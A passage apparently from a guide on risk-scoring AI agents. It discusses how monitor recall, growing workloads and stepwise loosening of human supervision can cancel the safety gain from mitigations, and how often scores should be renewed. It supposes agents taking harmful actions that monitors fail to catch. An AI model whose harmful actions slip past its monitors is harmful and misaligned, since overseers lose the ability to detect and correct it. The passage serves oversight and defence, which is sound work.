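In the earlier example, a monitor with 80% recall and the staff who answered its alerts cut the harm rate from 5% to 2%. If recall fell to 50% with a new model and nothing else changed, the harm rate would rise to about 3.1%. The number of alerts would also fall, so the agent would look safer.

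Differences in monitor recall also complicate comparisons between models. Astra drew about half as many flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding simulation. It may have behaved better, or the gap may be partly due to the monitors missing more of its harmful actions. A drop in recall from 80% to 40% would halve the flags with no change in behaviour. Testers can separate the two explanations by planting the same harmful actions in both models' transcripts, with reasoning typical of each model, and measuring recall again.

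AIVSS would record the change only as greater opacity. If the assessor raised the opacity factor from 0.5 to 1, the server agent's unmitigated score would rise by only 0.2. The company should therefore report the monitor's recall for each model separately rather than rely on the rating to show the loss.

### When a better score leads to wider autonomy

A revised score can lead to the most awkward cancelling event, in which a company sees that its agent is safer and gives it more jobs, more access or less supervision. Companies often test a mitigation so that they can make these changes. The changes cancel the score because the tests measured the agent under the old limits.

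Heavier use alone can cancel the gain from a mitigation. If a monitor cuts the harm rate from 5% to 2%, an agent that does 1,000 jobs a month causes 20 harmful episodes instead of 50. If the company then gives it 2,500 jobs a month, it causes 50 again.

A heavier workload can also weaken the mitigation. In the earlier test of human approvers, those with 20 requests a day missed 10% of the planted harmful ones, and those with 200 missed 40%. If the agent sends ten times as many requests to the same approvers, and the same share are harmful, 40 times as many harmful requests get through.

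Supervision can loosen in small steps that don't look like a change to the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj use a five-level scale that makes the steps visible:

1. A person approves every action.
2. A person can intervene, but the action goes ahead after a time limit.
3. A person reviews logs of the agent's actions each day.
4. The agent refers exceptions to a person, and nobody reviews routine actions.
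5. Nobody reviews individual actions.

Moving from level 1 to level 2 means that everything is approved while the reviewer is away, though a busy team may think the change is minor. The report entry should state the level, and any move up the scale should cancel the revision.

General surveys can't show how often this happens. Satta Chiris and Mishra cite a fall in global trust in fully autonomous AI from 43% to 27% in 2025, but a team that has worked with one agent for six months without an accident may trust that agent much more than it trusts AI in general. The company can instead use its own records to compare the share of actions that ran without approval, the number of systems the agent could reach and the number of jobs per reviewer in the months before and after the score improved.

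A change in autonomy affects every flaw in the agent. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, guidance from a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, recommends assessing an agent's autonomy and influence for the system as a whole, periodically and after significant changes. In the AIVSS formula, greater autonomy raises the scores of minor flaws most. Raising the autonomy factor from 0 to 1 adds about 0.4 to the score of a flaw with a CVSS base score of 6.0, but about 0.8 to one with a base score of 2.0. The company may therefore need to reassess flaws it had dismissed as unimportant.

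The company can still benefit from a safer agent by giving it more autonomy. It can first test the wider setting in a sandbox, with the larger number of jobs, the new permissions and the reduced supervision all in place. If the harm rate passes there, the company has evidence for allowing the setting in real work. It can then widen autonomy one step at a time and keep the earlier setting ready in case the live results are worse.

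### Renew the score before it expires

An expiry date forces a retest, which catches changes that nobody noticed. The right interval depends on how much harm the company could accept if the score became wrong the day after the test. Suppose the server agent does 1,000 risky jobs a month, and its harm rate returns unnoticed from 3.5% to 10%. That adds 65 harmful episodes a month, or about 195 before a 90-day expiry. If the company could tolerate only 65 extra episodes, it should renew the score every month.

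If no cancelling event has occurred, a smaller test may be enough. The testers could run 100 new jobs with the monitor on and renew the score if no more than six end in harm. An agent whose harm rate was still 3.5% would pass about 94% of the time. One whose rate had returned to 10% would pass about 12% of the time. With 200 jobs and a limit of 12 harmful ones, the agent with the 10% rate would pass only about 3% of the time.

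The testers need new jobs each time. They should also repeat the quick checks that don't depend on sampling, such as whether an alert still reaches a person and whether the agent's account still lacks access to the backups. If the agent fails the renewal test, the company should return to the pre-mitigation score while it investigates. It shouldn't keep running the short test until the agent passes, because an agent whose harm rate had returned to 10% would have about a 47% chance of passing at least one of five attempts at the 100-job test.
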